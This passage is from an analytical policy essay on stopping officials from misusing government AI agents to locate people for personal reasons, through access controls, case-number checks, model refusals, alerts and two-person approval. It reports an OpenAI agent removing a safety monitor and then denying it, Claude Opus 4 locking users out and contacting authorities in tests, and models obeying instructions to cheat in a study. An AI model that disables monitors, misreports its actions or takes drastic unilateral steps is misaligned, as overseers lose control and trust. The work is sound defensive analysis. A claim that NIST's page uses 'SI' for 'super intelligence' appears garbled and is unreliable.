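NIST began work on these questions in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a possible demonstration project, asks how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to handle an agent that acts on someone's behalf. It also asks how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. An investigator may have good reason to look up a person's car, employer or relatives in separate cases, but no good reason to have all that information in a single profile.

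The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and is taking further feedback on a rolling basis, according to the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity center, and the page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) In October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) became the second post in the series that began with *Back to the Future*. The project is meant to end with a practice guide that includes worked examples built in NIST's laboratories, but the guide does not exist yet.

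The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on the same problem. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that several groups discussed it at a recent meeting in San Francisco, where one session covered tracing what agents do with delegated authority. Flanagan found much of the discussion familiar because standards bodies have argued about delegation and accountability for decades.

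NIST says the basic tools for limiting agents, such as narrow and short-lived tokens, already exist, so agencies can start using them now. The concept paper's suggested uses are office work, computer security and software development, and the risks it raises are mostly unclear accountability and hijacked agents. Good standards on those points would let a database verify which official is asking, through which agent, and with what authority. They would still leave a gap for insider misuse, because the database could not tell whether the official has a proper reason for the request.

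### Matching data to a purpose

Older database research addresses how to restrict access by purpose. Byun and Li's *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* notes that ordinary access control concerns who may do what to which data, while privacy policies concern what the data is used for. It proposes labeling each piece of data with its intended purposes and requiring every request to include an access purpose. The database returns the data only if the purposes match.

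The matching uses a tree of purposes, with general ones above specific ones. A label lists allowed purposes and may also list prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose rules out everything below it and everything above it as well, presumably because a request made for a general purpose could include the prohibited use. Where the two lists conflict, the prohibition wins. So:

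permitted purposes = (allowed purposes and all below them) − (prohibited purposes and all below or above them)

The example agency might put "official business" at the top of its tree, with "investigation" and "administration" beneath it. "Investigation" would cover "fraud", "missing person" and "welfare check", and "administration" would cover "training" and "system testing". An ordinary home address has "investigation" as its allowed purpose, which also permits the three purposes below it. If a woman has moved to escape a violent husband and her address is in a protection program, her record has the same label plus a prohibition on "welfare check". The prohibition also excludes the two purposes above "welfare check", leaving only "fraud" and "missing person". A request for "investigation" no longer opens her record, so the official has to name one of those two purposes.

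Suppose an investigator on a fraud case needs a suspect's address and asks the agent for it. The agent sends the request with the purpose "fraud", and the database returns the address because that purpose is on the permitted list for ordinary addresses.

One of the agency's ten misusers then asks where his former partner lives. His real purpose is personal and isn't in the tree, so an honest request would return nothing. He chooses "fraud" instead and gets the address, just as his colleague did.

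The rule still has some value against people like him. Several officials in the recorded cases, including the Idaho sheriff who looked up his wife's car, said they had been practicing or testing the system. In this tree, neither "training" nor "system testing" allows access to a home address. An official who wanted one would have to claim a made-up investigation, and would struggle to explain that afterwards as a test.

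Byun and Li recognize that working out the true purpose of a request is "not trivial". Their solution is to tie purposes to job roles and add conditions, so an agency might let only the fraud team give "fraud" as a purpose, and only on shift. This limits which false purposes an official can give, but someone on the fraud team could still claim "fraud" for a personal search. Their examples come mostly from companies that want to keep privacy promises to customers, such as not using children's data for marketing. Employees there usually have little reason to lie about their purpose, unlike an official trying to find an ex.

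### Why stated reasons fail

When police officers enter their own reasons for searching license plate camera records, those reasons can be too vague to check. DeFlock Joplin, a group of Missouri residents critical of the cameras, obtained search logs from the Joplin police. By the group's count, officers had given a one-word reason, such as "drugs" or "suspicious", for 85 percent of their searches and had tied less than 3 percent to a criminal case, The Washington Post reported. Most of the others may well have been legitimate police work, but nobody can tell which ones from the log.

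The residents found the suspicious searches by sorting the log by how often each plate appeared. One user had made almost a quarter of the department's searches in 2025, including nearly 400 for a single plate and nearly 150 for another, according to KSMU's *Joplin residents investigating city’s use of Flock Cameras* (2026). The local radio station tentatively confirmed the group's findings. The department said it had learned of a possible violation in December 2025, and it dismissed an employee.

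Stating a reason more specifically does not make it more reliable. The Wisconsin officer who allegedly looked up his girlfriend's car labeled the searches "welfare" checks. Any sensible menu of police purposes would include that option, because checking on people's welfare is an everyday police task. An affidavit alleges that he actually wanted to know whether she had gone to a clinic to end a pregnancy. He has pleaded not guilty.

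Flock has tried several versions of the reason field. In June 2025 it introduced a filter to block searches that state law forbids, such as abortion-related searches in Illinois. Officers soon found that the system accepted "investigation" or even "hehehe", according to a post by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026). Flock then moved to a drop-down menu, which in the ACLU's view simply gave officers a list of acceptable answers. In a letter titled *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, company executive Colwell says that every search since December 2025 has required an offense type from that menu, and that this makes audit reports clearer. Both can be right, because a menu produces a log that a supervisor can sort but doesn't prevent officers from choosing a false reason.

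Many institutions still rely on stated reasons. The FBI requires written justifications for some searches about Americans, and European police must keep logs showing why an officer consulted a record.

AI agents could make written reasons less informative than they are now. Careless misusers who have to type a reason often type nonsense, which a reviewer can spot. If the agent writes the reason instead, all 10 million of the example agency's tasks will come with a fluent, relevant-sounding sentence, including the 500 improper ones. An agency should therefore at least store the official's own words alongside anything the agent writes.

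### Case numbers and checks against the case file

A case number differs from a reason because a reviewer can check it. The options compare roughly like this:

| What the system requires | How a misuser gets past it | Honest work it gets in the way of |
|---|---|---|
| A reason in free text | Types any plausible word | Hardly any |
| A purpose from a menu | Picks one from the list | Hardly any |
| A case number | Uses the number of an unrelated open case | Searches made before a case exists |
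| A case number, with an automatic check that the person belongs to the case | Adds the person to the file, or targets someone who is really in it | New leads, and searches by description |

Jay Stanley of the ACLU told The Washington Post that requiring a case number should be standard practice, because it could "make lying harder and detection easier" in departments managed well enough to care. If an officer enters the number of an unrelated case, anyone with access to the file can disprove the claim. For example, the file might concern stolen copper while the plate belongs to the officer's ex-wife. Flock's audit tool also flags an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers, according to Techlicious, a consumer technology site.

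Flock made case codes optional in July 2025. In August 2026, Langley announced that every police search would need a code by the end of that year (*Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, 2026). The code is to come from the department's own records system and tie the search to a specific case before the search runs, according to the Associated Press (Rankin and Lauer, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, 2026). Langley's announcement does not mention any check that the license plate is related to the case.

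Civil liberties groups were unimpressed, even though some of them had asked for the change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) quotes Langley's concession on case numbers: "They're right. I think it should be required." The foundation itself thinks police should need a judge's warrant to search historical plate data. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing", since officers would still decide for themselves whom to search for. The ACLU post treats the case code as another reason field and predicts that it will fail like the others. That seems too pessimistic if the software accepts only numbers that exist in the records system, because it would then reject entries like "hehehe", although officers could still enter a real number from the wrong case.

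Software can automatically catch a search entered under an unrelated case number. It compares the person or plate in the search with the people, vehicles and places in the case file, and stops or flags the search if it finds no connection. If an official searches for a former partner who is in none of his cases, the search fails this check whichever case number he enters.

Investigators, however, spend much of their time on people who are not in the file yet. If that is true of one task in ten at the example agency, the check would find no match for 1 million tasks a year. Blocking them all would halt investigations. If the system instead let them through and flagged them for review, all 500 improper tasks would be among them, assuming that no misuser had tampered with a file. The improper share would rise tenfold, from one in 20,000 tasks to one in 2,000 flagged tasks, but reviewers would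 still have 4,000 tasks to read every working day.

The agent's software can help shorten the list of flagged tasks by recording how the agent reached each person. For example, an investigator might ask about a gray pickup seen outside the Mill Street warehouse without knowing whose it is. The warehouse is in the case file, a camera near it recorded the plate, and the registry linked the plate to an owner. The system could accept anyone the agent reached through such a chain and flag only people the official named who had no link to the case. If that cut flagged tasks to one in 100 of all tasks, there would be 100,000 of them a year, and one in 200 of those would be improper.

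Searches by description, such as one for small blue cars near a gym, don't include a name, so the software can instead compare the place and hours searched with the agency's open cases. If no open case involves the gym, the search has no apparent official purpose.

A determined official can still defeat the check by falsely listing his former partner as a witness in a case. This is riskier for him than typing a false reason, because colleagues, prosecutors and perhaps defense lawyers will read the case file. The agency must also prevent the agent from editing the part of the file that sets its permissions. Otherwise, the official could have it add the name and run the search with one instruction. The check also doesn't protect a real witness in whom an investigator has taken a personal interest, because her name belongs in the file.

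### Emergencies and delay

Police objections to such rules are mostly about speed. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises agencies and technology vendors, told The Washington Post that needing plate data is usually "a timeliness thing", and that waiting could keep officers from responding to active threats. Quinn was talking about warrants, which require a judge. Entering a case number takes seconds, so his objection is much weaker against that requirement. It applies mainly in the first minutes of an emergency, such as when a child has just disappeared and nobody has opened a case.

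Flock's rule lets agencies bypass the case code in an emergency, and the system flags each such search for an administrator. WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*, a CNN story carried by a Buffalo television station, gives the company's wording as "genuine emergencies". But the officer running the search decides what counts as genuine, at least until someone reviews it, and an officer tracking a partner out of jealousy could write "I was worried about her" as the reason.

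How well the emergency exception works depends on how well reviewers check the claims. If 1 percent of the example agency's tasks claimed an emergency, reviewers would face 100,000 claims a year, or 400 each working day. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would take about 33 hours a day, enough work for four full-time staff. An agency that assigned the job to one busy supervisor would soon have a backlog, and officials would learn that nobody reads the claims. In a small department, the administrator may also be the chief, as in Braselton.

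An agency can reduce the number of claims by issuing a provisional case number as soon as an urgent call comes in. The officer searches under that number at once, and someone later either turns it into a full case or asks why there isn't one.

### When a task drifts from its purpose

All these checks can take place before the agent starts work. The agent then decides its own next steps, which may depart from what the official asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the result authority drift, meaning that the permission in force becomes broader, longer-lasting or harder to trace to a person than the one originally granted.

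Suppose the agent identifies the owner of the gray pickup and finds that he is rarely at home. It looks up his sister, then her address, then the recent movements of her car, in case he is staying with her. Each query is within the agent's permissions and follows sensibly from the one before, but the investigator never asked about the sister, and no person decided to run a location search on her.

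A dishonest official can produce the same effect deliberately. He starts a proper task under a real case number and then adds, "Also, where has this plate been since Friday?" If the software treats the whole conversation as one approved session, it accepts the second request under the first one's case number. The system should therefore check each new instruction as a new task. If he later blames the agent for the plate search, the stored instructions would usually show whether he asked for it.

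Ordinary tokens do not deal with drift because, as *Bounded Agents* explains, they fix an agent's access to a resource when they are issued, regardless of what the agent has done since or which permitted searches it has combined. The paper also says that authority should narrow each time one agent passes work to another, which current tokens do not enforce. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that if someone withdraws a permission during a long task, the change must interrupt the agent. For example, an investigator taken off a case in the morning should not receive the agent's results that afternoon.

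The remedy is to check again at each query. If the average task at the example agency involves five queries, that makes 50 million checks a year, or about seven a second during eight-hour working days. Computers can do this easily, and Byun and Li found that purpose checks inside a database added little overhead.

Wrongly blocking legitimate queries is a bigger problem. Suppose each check has a 1 percent chance of blocking a legitimate query, perhaps because a clerk has misspelled a name in the case file. With one check per task, 1 percent of tasks are wrongly blocked, or 400 each working day. With five checks, the share rises to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent, which is roughly 1,960 tasks a day. Each investigator would then have about one legitimate task interrupted per day, compared with one a week under a single check. People who meet that many false alarms look for ways around the system,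 and the emergency button is the easiest one to use.

A compromise is to check again only when the agent turns to a new person or a new kind of record. If that happens twice in a typical task, the number of wrong stops falls to about 800 a day. The agent would have to pause before looking up the sister, but not before opening a second page of the owner's file. However, repeated searches for the same person would pass without another check, and most of the recorded stalking cases consisted of repeated searches. A cap on how often an agent may locate one person under one case would block some of them.

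Some designs ask the user to approve each new step. An investigator running 20 five-step tasks a day would get 100 requests. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. The method fails against insider misuse even if people read every word, because an investigator who wants someone's address for personal reasons is also the one approving each step.

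## Training the AI model to refuse or report misuse

An investigator who has permission to search home addresses and a real case number to enter can get past most limits on access, even if his reason for searching is personal. But the agent's language model still has to process his request. A records clerk who received the same request could refuse it or report it. Developers can also train a model to refuse, and an agency could set it up to report the request.

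### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it will continue almost any text it is given. Its developer then trains it on example conversations, some of which contain refusals. Later, the model produces many answers, people or other AI models score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the graders consistently give low scores to answers that help someone stalk a former partner, the model gives fewer of them. This training makes refusals more likely but doesn't add a fixed rule to the code, so a request that the model refuses in one wording may succeed in another.

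Graders need a standard, and some companies publish theirs. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and states that it plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec.

The agency can add its own instructions, which the agent's software places before every conversation. One might be "Search for a named person only under an open case assigned to the user." OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then those from the user. In a government agent, the developer is the agency or its contractor, and the user is the investigator. If he types that the chief has lifted the rule, the model should ignore the claim. Text that the agent finds in a file has no authority by default, so a permission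 he plants in a case note should not work either.

Finally, a separate filter, often a smaller model, can check the request or the answer and block it. An official cannot argue with the filter as he can with the main model, but the filter usually receives only the same text as the main model.

### What the published principles ask

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action,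 and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people clearly include a woman whose former partner is looking for her address, even though she takes no part in the conversation.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order of authority essentially unchanged in the new version. The description of the top-level rules, which neither an agency nor an official can override, now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information or breaking applicable laws. Mowshowitz also found a new note that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the work, which matters where one agent can ask another for help.

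The superseded 2025 version shows how hard it is to write a privacy rule that suits investigators. It barred the model from answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information was somewhere online. The model could give out a mayor's office number but not her personal cell phone number, and developers could not switch the rule off. Taken literally, the rule would stop a detective's agent from finding a witness's home address. OpenAI added that what counts as private depends partly on context, and an agency would presumably argue that a police investigation makes requests for home addresses acceptable. But if working for the police is enough to make them acceptable, an officer could also request a former partner's address.

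The 2025 version also let the model reorganize personal information the user supplied, such as an alumni directory with phone numbers, because the user already had it. An official could use that exception by exporting records himself and asking the agent to sort through them.

Anthropic relies more on judgment than on rules. Its constitution includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, and suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send the same message. Because only one task in 20,000 at the example agency is improper, a model that reasoned this way should run almost every address search, unless the official's own words revealed an improper purpose.

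Anthropic's and OpenAI's strictest prohibitions address larger abuses than an official's misuse of an AI agent for personal ends. Anthropic's absolute rule on abuse of power concerns attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, and OpenAI's red lines cover persecution and mass surveillance. An official who follows one person falls far below those thresholds, so the model has to rely on its ordinary rules and judgment. The principles are also only aims, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

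### What people and models did when told to cheat

An official who uses an AI agent may no longer need a colleague who might have refused, so it matters whether models refuse as often as people do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game. Participants watched ten die rolls and reported the results. For each roll, they earned as many cents as the number they reported, so they could make money by lying.

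In the first of the four main studies, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. That share was about 75 percent among people who had to give the program an explicit rule for each roll, and about half among those who chose example data to train it. When people only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose full accuracy. The researchers think vague controls make cheating easier because people can get the lie they want without spelling it out.

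Officials can also ask an agent vague questions, such as whether there is "anything concerning" about a certain woman. But they write their requests in ordinary language, which produced much less cheating than the dial did. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for a human or a machine to report the rolls. Participants said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

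The models obeyed instructions to cheat far more often than people did. The researchers recruited 975 people and paid them to follow the instructions, but about half of those told to cheat as much as possible refused. Given such instructions, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. A fourth study used a tax game, in which participants reported their earnings and paid 35 percent of the reported amount to the Red Cross. Across the die and tax games, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models carried out about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game.

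Köbis and colleagues then added one of three warnings, either to the system instructions or to the end of the user's request. The warnings were a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a prohibition on misreporting rolls "under any circumstances". In the die game, GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the warnings in either position. The other three models kept cheating in most cases unless the prohibition came at the end of the request. Putting the prohibition there also worked best in the tax game, though some of the milder warnings helped in that game too.

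An agency could copy the most effective method by having its software add a prohibition to every request. The researchers consider this hard to scale because each kind of wrongdoing needs its own prohibition, though that matters less for an agency worried mainly about personal searches. The greater difficulty is that a model told never to search for personal reasons has to recognize a motive that the official is hiding, whereas the models in the experiment were given both the true roll and the instruction to misreport it.

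The comparison with people may also overstate how often government employees would refuse improper requests. The participants who refused gave up only a small payment from a stranger, whereas a crime analyst who refuses a detective has to work with that detective the next day.

All four models are now several generations old, so their compliance rates don't show how a model bought in late 2026 would behave. Newer models are not necessarily better at refusing, since the three newer ones in the study responded less to warnings than GPT-4 did. The researchers suggest that developers may have optimized them more strongly to please users. The published principles have changed since those tests, but an agency still needs to test the model it plans to use with its own list of improper requests, and repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model.

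### One request in two wordings

One misuser at the example agency might write: "My ex moved out in May and won't tell me where she's living. Find her address and what she's driving." Any model trained on the published principles should refuse, because he has stated a personal purpose and described a woman who is avoiding him.

He could instead write: "Need current address and vehicle for a witness in the Mill Street case. The address on file is out of date." He would add her name and the case number. The agent would run the same searches and return the same address, but this request looks like many that investigators send every day, so a model that refused it would be useless for finding witnesses.

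In 2025, OpenAI left some misuse to account-level controls, noting that the model will often lack "sufficient context" to judge. It told the model to assume good intentions when a request was ambiguous, and never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. For a public chatbot, this avoids questioning millions of people about their motives. A government agency has more reason to ask, and its software can require a case number before the request reaches the model. A question from the model would mostly lead a dishonest official to invent a better story, though that story would then be on record.

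A human colleague might know that the detective was going through a divorce and recognize his wife's name. A model could sometimes know this too. The October 2026 Spec has a new section on how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants. If the detective has used the same agent to draft emails to his divorce lawyer, it may be able to tell that the supposed witness is his wife. But the agency would then be using its staff's private correspondence to police them, and many would object. A cautious misuser could also avoid using the agent for anything private.

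Refusals will therefore stop mainly careless or impulsive officials. If one in five of the example agency's 500 improper requests reveals its purpose, and the model refuses 90 percent of those, it stops 90 improper searches a year. If it also wrongly refuses one in 1,000 legitimate tasks, it blocks about 10,000 legitimate tasks a year, or 40 each working day, and only about one refusal in 112 would be correct.

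Officials would also reword and resubmit some of the 90 refused requests. An honest investigator will often rephrase a refused request too, but he has no reason to change the facts. If an official asks about "my ex" and two minutes later calls the same person "a witness", the two requests together are much stronger evidence of misuse than either one alone. A system that doesn't keep records of refused requests would lose that evidence.

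### Law-following AI

Some legal scholars want AI agents' refusals to be based on the law. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would be loyal to the person it works for only within the law, and would refuse illegal instructions. Older proposals required programmers to translate each law into code, but the paper points out that current models can read statutes and reason about them in ordinary language. It proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons in every respect.

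The proposal is appealing for government work. A public employee can refuse an unlawful order and may face personal consequences for obeying it, but an AI agent doing the same job faces no such consequences. A legal standard also has more democratic authority than a company's list of values, and an agency would find it harder to dismiss as the vendor's political views.

Whether an agent refuses personal misuse depends largely on which rules it treats as law. In a state that, unlike Georgia, has not made it a specific crime, searching a license plate for personal reasons may violate only department policy, and an agent that followed only criminal statutes might run the search. To prevent this, the agency would have to add its own policies to the rules the agent must obey.

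Critics can also object that the law is often unclear, and that a model that refuses whenever it has doubts would in effect be deciding legal questions that belong to courts and agency lawyers. But if the agency's lawyers could overrule the model, it would offer little protection against unlawful orders from senior officials. This objection carries less weight for personal misuse, because agency lawyers are unlikely to defend an official's search for his ex-wife. The difficulty there is factual, because even a model with perfect knowledge of the law could not tell from the law alone whether it was helping an official legally look up a witness or illegally stalk a former partner.

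### Government models and vendors' limits

Agencies have good reason to want models that refuse less. Intelligence analysts routinely read about weapons, violence and espionage, and an ordinary commercial model may refuse to work with such material. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and said they refuse less when handling classified information.

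A model can discuss a bomb plot freely and still refuse to help an analyst track his girlfriend. But training that reduces refusals in one area may weaken them in another, which is another reason to test for personal misuse separately. An agency that runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and modify, can also remove the refusals through further training, deliberately or by accident.

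Early in 2026, the Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over whether a vendor may restrict what the government does with the vendor's model. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the dispute went to court.

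The government's best argument was that elected officials and the law should determine how the military operates, and that a supplier should not have a veto. On the other side, a supplier knows better than its customer where its model is unreliable, and surveillance law was written before software could assemble a profile of anyone in minutes.

The dispute was about what the government may do as a matter of policy. An official who looks up an ex is breaking his own agency's rules, so a vendor that trains its model to refuse him is helping to enforce those rules. Neither party had an evident reason to oppose that. Still, a contract that permits "any lawful use" could discourage a vendor from training its model to refuse anything, since some refusals will inevitably block lawful work. The agency can avoid this by stating in the contract that it wants the model to refuse personal searches.

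European rules put more of the responsibility on model makers. Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little of the EU's AI Act addresses malicious misuse of agents, but the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures to prevent it.

### Letting the model alert an inspector general

An official whom the model refuses can reword his request, make a phone call or search the database himself. Reporting him would be more useful, but the leading companies have instructed their models not to report people on their own initiative. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec barred the model from acting as an enforcer of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example. OpenAI instead uses separate software to scan for violations, and people review the results before the company refers anyone to the police. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to rule out unauthorized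 whistleblowing for now because the company does not yet trust Claude's judgment enough.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a risk that appeared in tests with fictional wrongdoing. When the model had powerful tools and instructions to act boldly, it sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement.

The companies' principles do appear to allow alerts that the agency has authorized. If the agency instructs the agent to send certain requests to the agency's inspector general, the model is following its operator's instructions. In its 2024 framework, the Executive Office of the President told national security agencies to maintain channels, with protections, through which staff could report improper uses of high-impact AI. These channels were meant for human staff, but an agency could also send an agent's alerts through them.

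Software that scans logs can look for patterns across months of activity. The model has the advantage of reading the whole conversation as it happens, including an official's remark about an ex, the model's refusal and the official's new story. It might also detect a request to leave a search out of the case notes.

Even a very accurate model would accuse many innocent people. Assume that it sends an alert when an official's words suggest a personal motive, and that 100 of the example agency's 500 improper tasks give such a sign. The false alerts depend on how often it misreads legitimate work:

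| Legitimate tasks that trigger an alert | False alerts a year | Correct alerts a year | Share correct | False alerts per investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | About 1 in 100 | Five a year |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 11 | One every two years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 in 2 | One every 20 years |

At a rate of one in 10,000, the inspector general would receive four or five alerts each working day, which a small team could read. But if the errors fell at random, about 63 percent of honest investigators would have at least one report against them within two years. The 100 correct alerts might also identify very few people, possibly only two of the ten misusers, because someone who carelessly mentions an ex to the AI model probably does so repeatedly.

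The errors would also fall most often on investigators whose legitimate requests resemble misuse. An investigator who handles domestic violence has to ask where a man's former wife lives and whether he has been near her house. One who investigates police misconduct has to look up colleagues and their partners. The people who protect victims of stalking would therefore attract more suspicion than those who investigate car theft. Some investigators would stop using the agent for sensitive cases, or describe their work in the blandest terms they could. Either reaction would leave reviewers with less information about honest requests and make dishonest ones harder to pick out.

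The model's own account is not reliable enough to support an accusation. Constantin notes OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An alert should therefore include the official's exact words and the agent's searches, so that the reviewer doesn't have to depend on the model's summary.

An agency that wants to try alerts could start with narrow triggers, such as an official stating a personal purpose or changing the facts after a refusal. Someone in the inspector general's office would read the exchange and check the case file before anyone opened an inquiry, and the alert would stay out of the official's personnel record. The agency could also tell its staff exactly what triggers an alert. Some misusers would then word their requests more carefully, but others who had assumed nobody would read their requests might not send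 them.

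## Requiring a second person's approval

An investigator can probably get the model to run a search on a former romantic partner by describing that person as a witness. A colleague who has to approve the search might ask why the witness isn't in the case file. Two-person rules, which require such approval, are best known for their use with nuclear weapons, where one person's mistake or crime could be catastrophic.

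### From nuclear weapons to the NSA

The U.S. Air Force instruction *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets up "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Both people must have a certificate of reliability, know the safety requirements of the task, and be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorized act promptly. Two people who hold only interim certificates may not form a pair. A violation occurs as soon as someone alone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they do nothing.

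Crews that launch Minuteman missiles follow a stricter two-person rule. Two officers compare the code in a launch order with a code in a sealed envelope, which they keep in a safe with two locks. Neither officer can open both locks. The sealed code lets each officer verify the order without relying on the other's word. Someone who approves a database search needs a similar way to check the request independently, and the case file is the obvious source.

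The NSA adopted the idea after Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator, copied a huge number of its files. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress in June 2013 that about 1,000 administrators, most of them contractors, had similar access. Nextgov's *NSA Targets Systems Admins to Prevent Snowden-Type Leaks* (2013) reported that Alexander was considering employing fewer administrators and having staff pair up before they opened classified documents. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reported that the two people would have comparable authority and experience. A junior technician would find it hard to stop a senior one.

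By July, Alexander said the rule was in force. An administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and people could enter the locked server rooms only in pairs. In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a news report in which Alexander warned that the change would take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

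### What inspectors found in 2016

Three years later, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reviewed the NSA's progress. The agency had drawn up 40 security measures after the leak, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34. The inspectors examined seven that they considered especially important. They found that the NSA had carried out two effectively and two partially, but had not effectively carried out the other three.

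Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms was one of the two partial successes. The inspectors visited four sites and found consistent procedures for authorizing people to enter. But at three of the sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, they saw unlocked server racks, so anyone who got through the door could reach equipment that should have been behind a second lock. The NSA also had no guidance on managing the rack keys.

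The NSA's effort to reduce the number of people with special access went worse. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many people had it. Officials said they had kept the count in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. The agency withdrew special access from some users, made them reapply, and then reported a reduction. But the number rose steadily afterwards. The inspectors concluded that the NSA had reported some measures as complete when it had only partly carried them out.

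In its reply, the NSA called its progress "a good news story" and said it had acted urgently after an unforeseen breach. That is a fair defense of a slow start, but a weaker defense of reporting unfinished work as finished. The audit covered only a few sites and measures, and FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) describes the published version as heavily redacted, so it gives only a partial picture of the program.

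The NSA's rule restricted administrators who could copy whole collections of files. The employees in the LOVEINT cases mostly used the ordinary tools of their jobs to look up lovers, so a locked server room would not have stopped them. The audit is still useful to an agency that plans to require approval for AI agents' searches, because it shows that people may not follow a written rule. The inspectors found the unlocked racks by going to the rooms and trying them. An agency can test its approval system the same way, by submitting improper requests and counting how many are approved.

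### Dual authorization and separation of duties

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's catalog of security measures, calls the two-person rule dual authorization. Two authorized people must approve a command or other action before the system carries it out. NIST says this reduces the risk from insiders and advises agencies to consider rotating the duty so that the same two people do not always work together. It also tells them to consider the danger of delay when public safety requires an immediate response.

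Separation of duties, a related control, divides a job among several people so that no one can both commit an abuse and hide it. In NIST's example, the staff who manage access to a system do not also manage its audits. At the example agency, an investigator should not be able to choose his own approver, and approvers should not also review the approvals later.

The catalog leaves each agency to list the actions that need dual authorization. An agency could list only a few technical commands and never require approval for a search about a person. The FBI requires an attorney to approve some of its searches, but most of the recorded police misuse involved systems that one officer could search alone.

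### How many approvers an agency would need

The example agency's investigators give their agents 40,000 tasks each working day. If a colleague spent three minutes approving each task, the approvals would take 2,000 hours a day, enough to occupy 250 people for eight hours each. The agency would need one full-time approver for every eight investigators, which no agency is likely to pay for.

If only the most sensitive 2 percent of tasks need approval, the number falls to 800 a day. Reviewing these takes 40 hours, a day's work for five full-time approvers. The agency would need six or seven, because requests arrive unevenly and people take holidays. With exactly five, a busy morning would produce a queue that lasted all day, and investigators would start looking for ways around it.

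The saving is worthwhile only if the 2 percent includes most of the misuse. If the agency picked tasks at random, it would expect to catch ten of the 500 improper ones. It would do much better to use the check against the case file, which flagged as few as one task in 100. At that rate, the check would flag 400 tasks a day, and over a year these would include all 500 improper tasks, provided that no misuser had tampered with a file. The agency could use the other 400 daily approvals for tasks that are dangerous even when the person does belong to the case.

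### Which agent actions need approval

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly in May with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends classifying an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends that people approve high-impact actions in advance, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. Keeping that decision away from the agent is especially important for preventing insider misuse, because an official could otherwise word a request so that the agent classified it as too minor to need approval.

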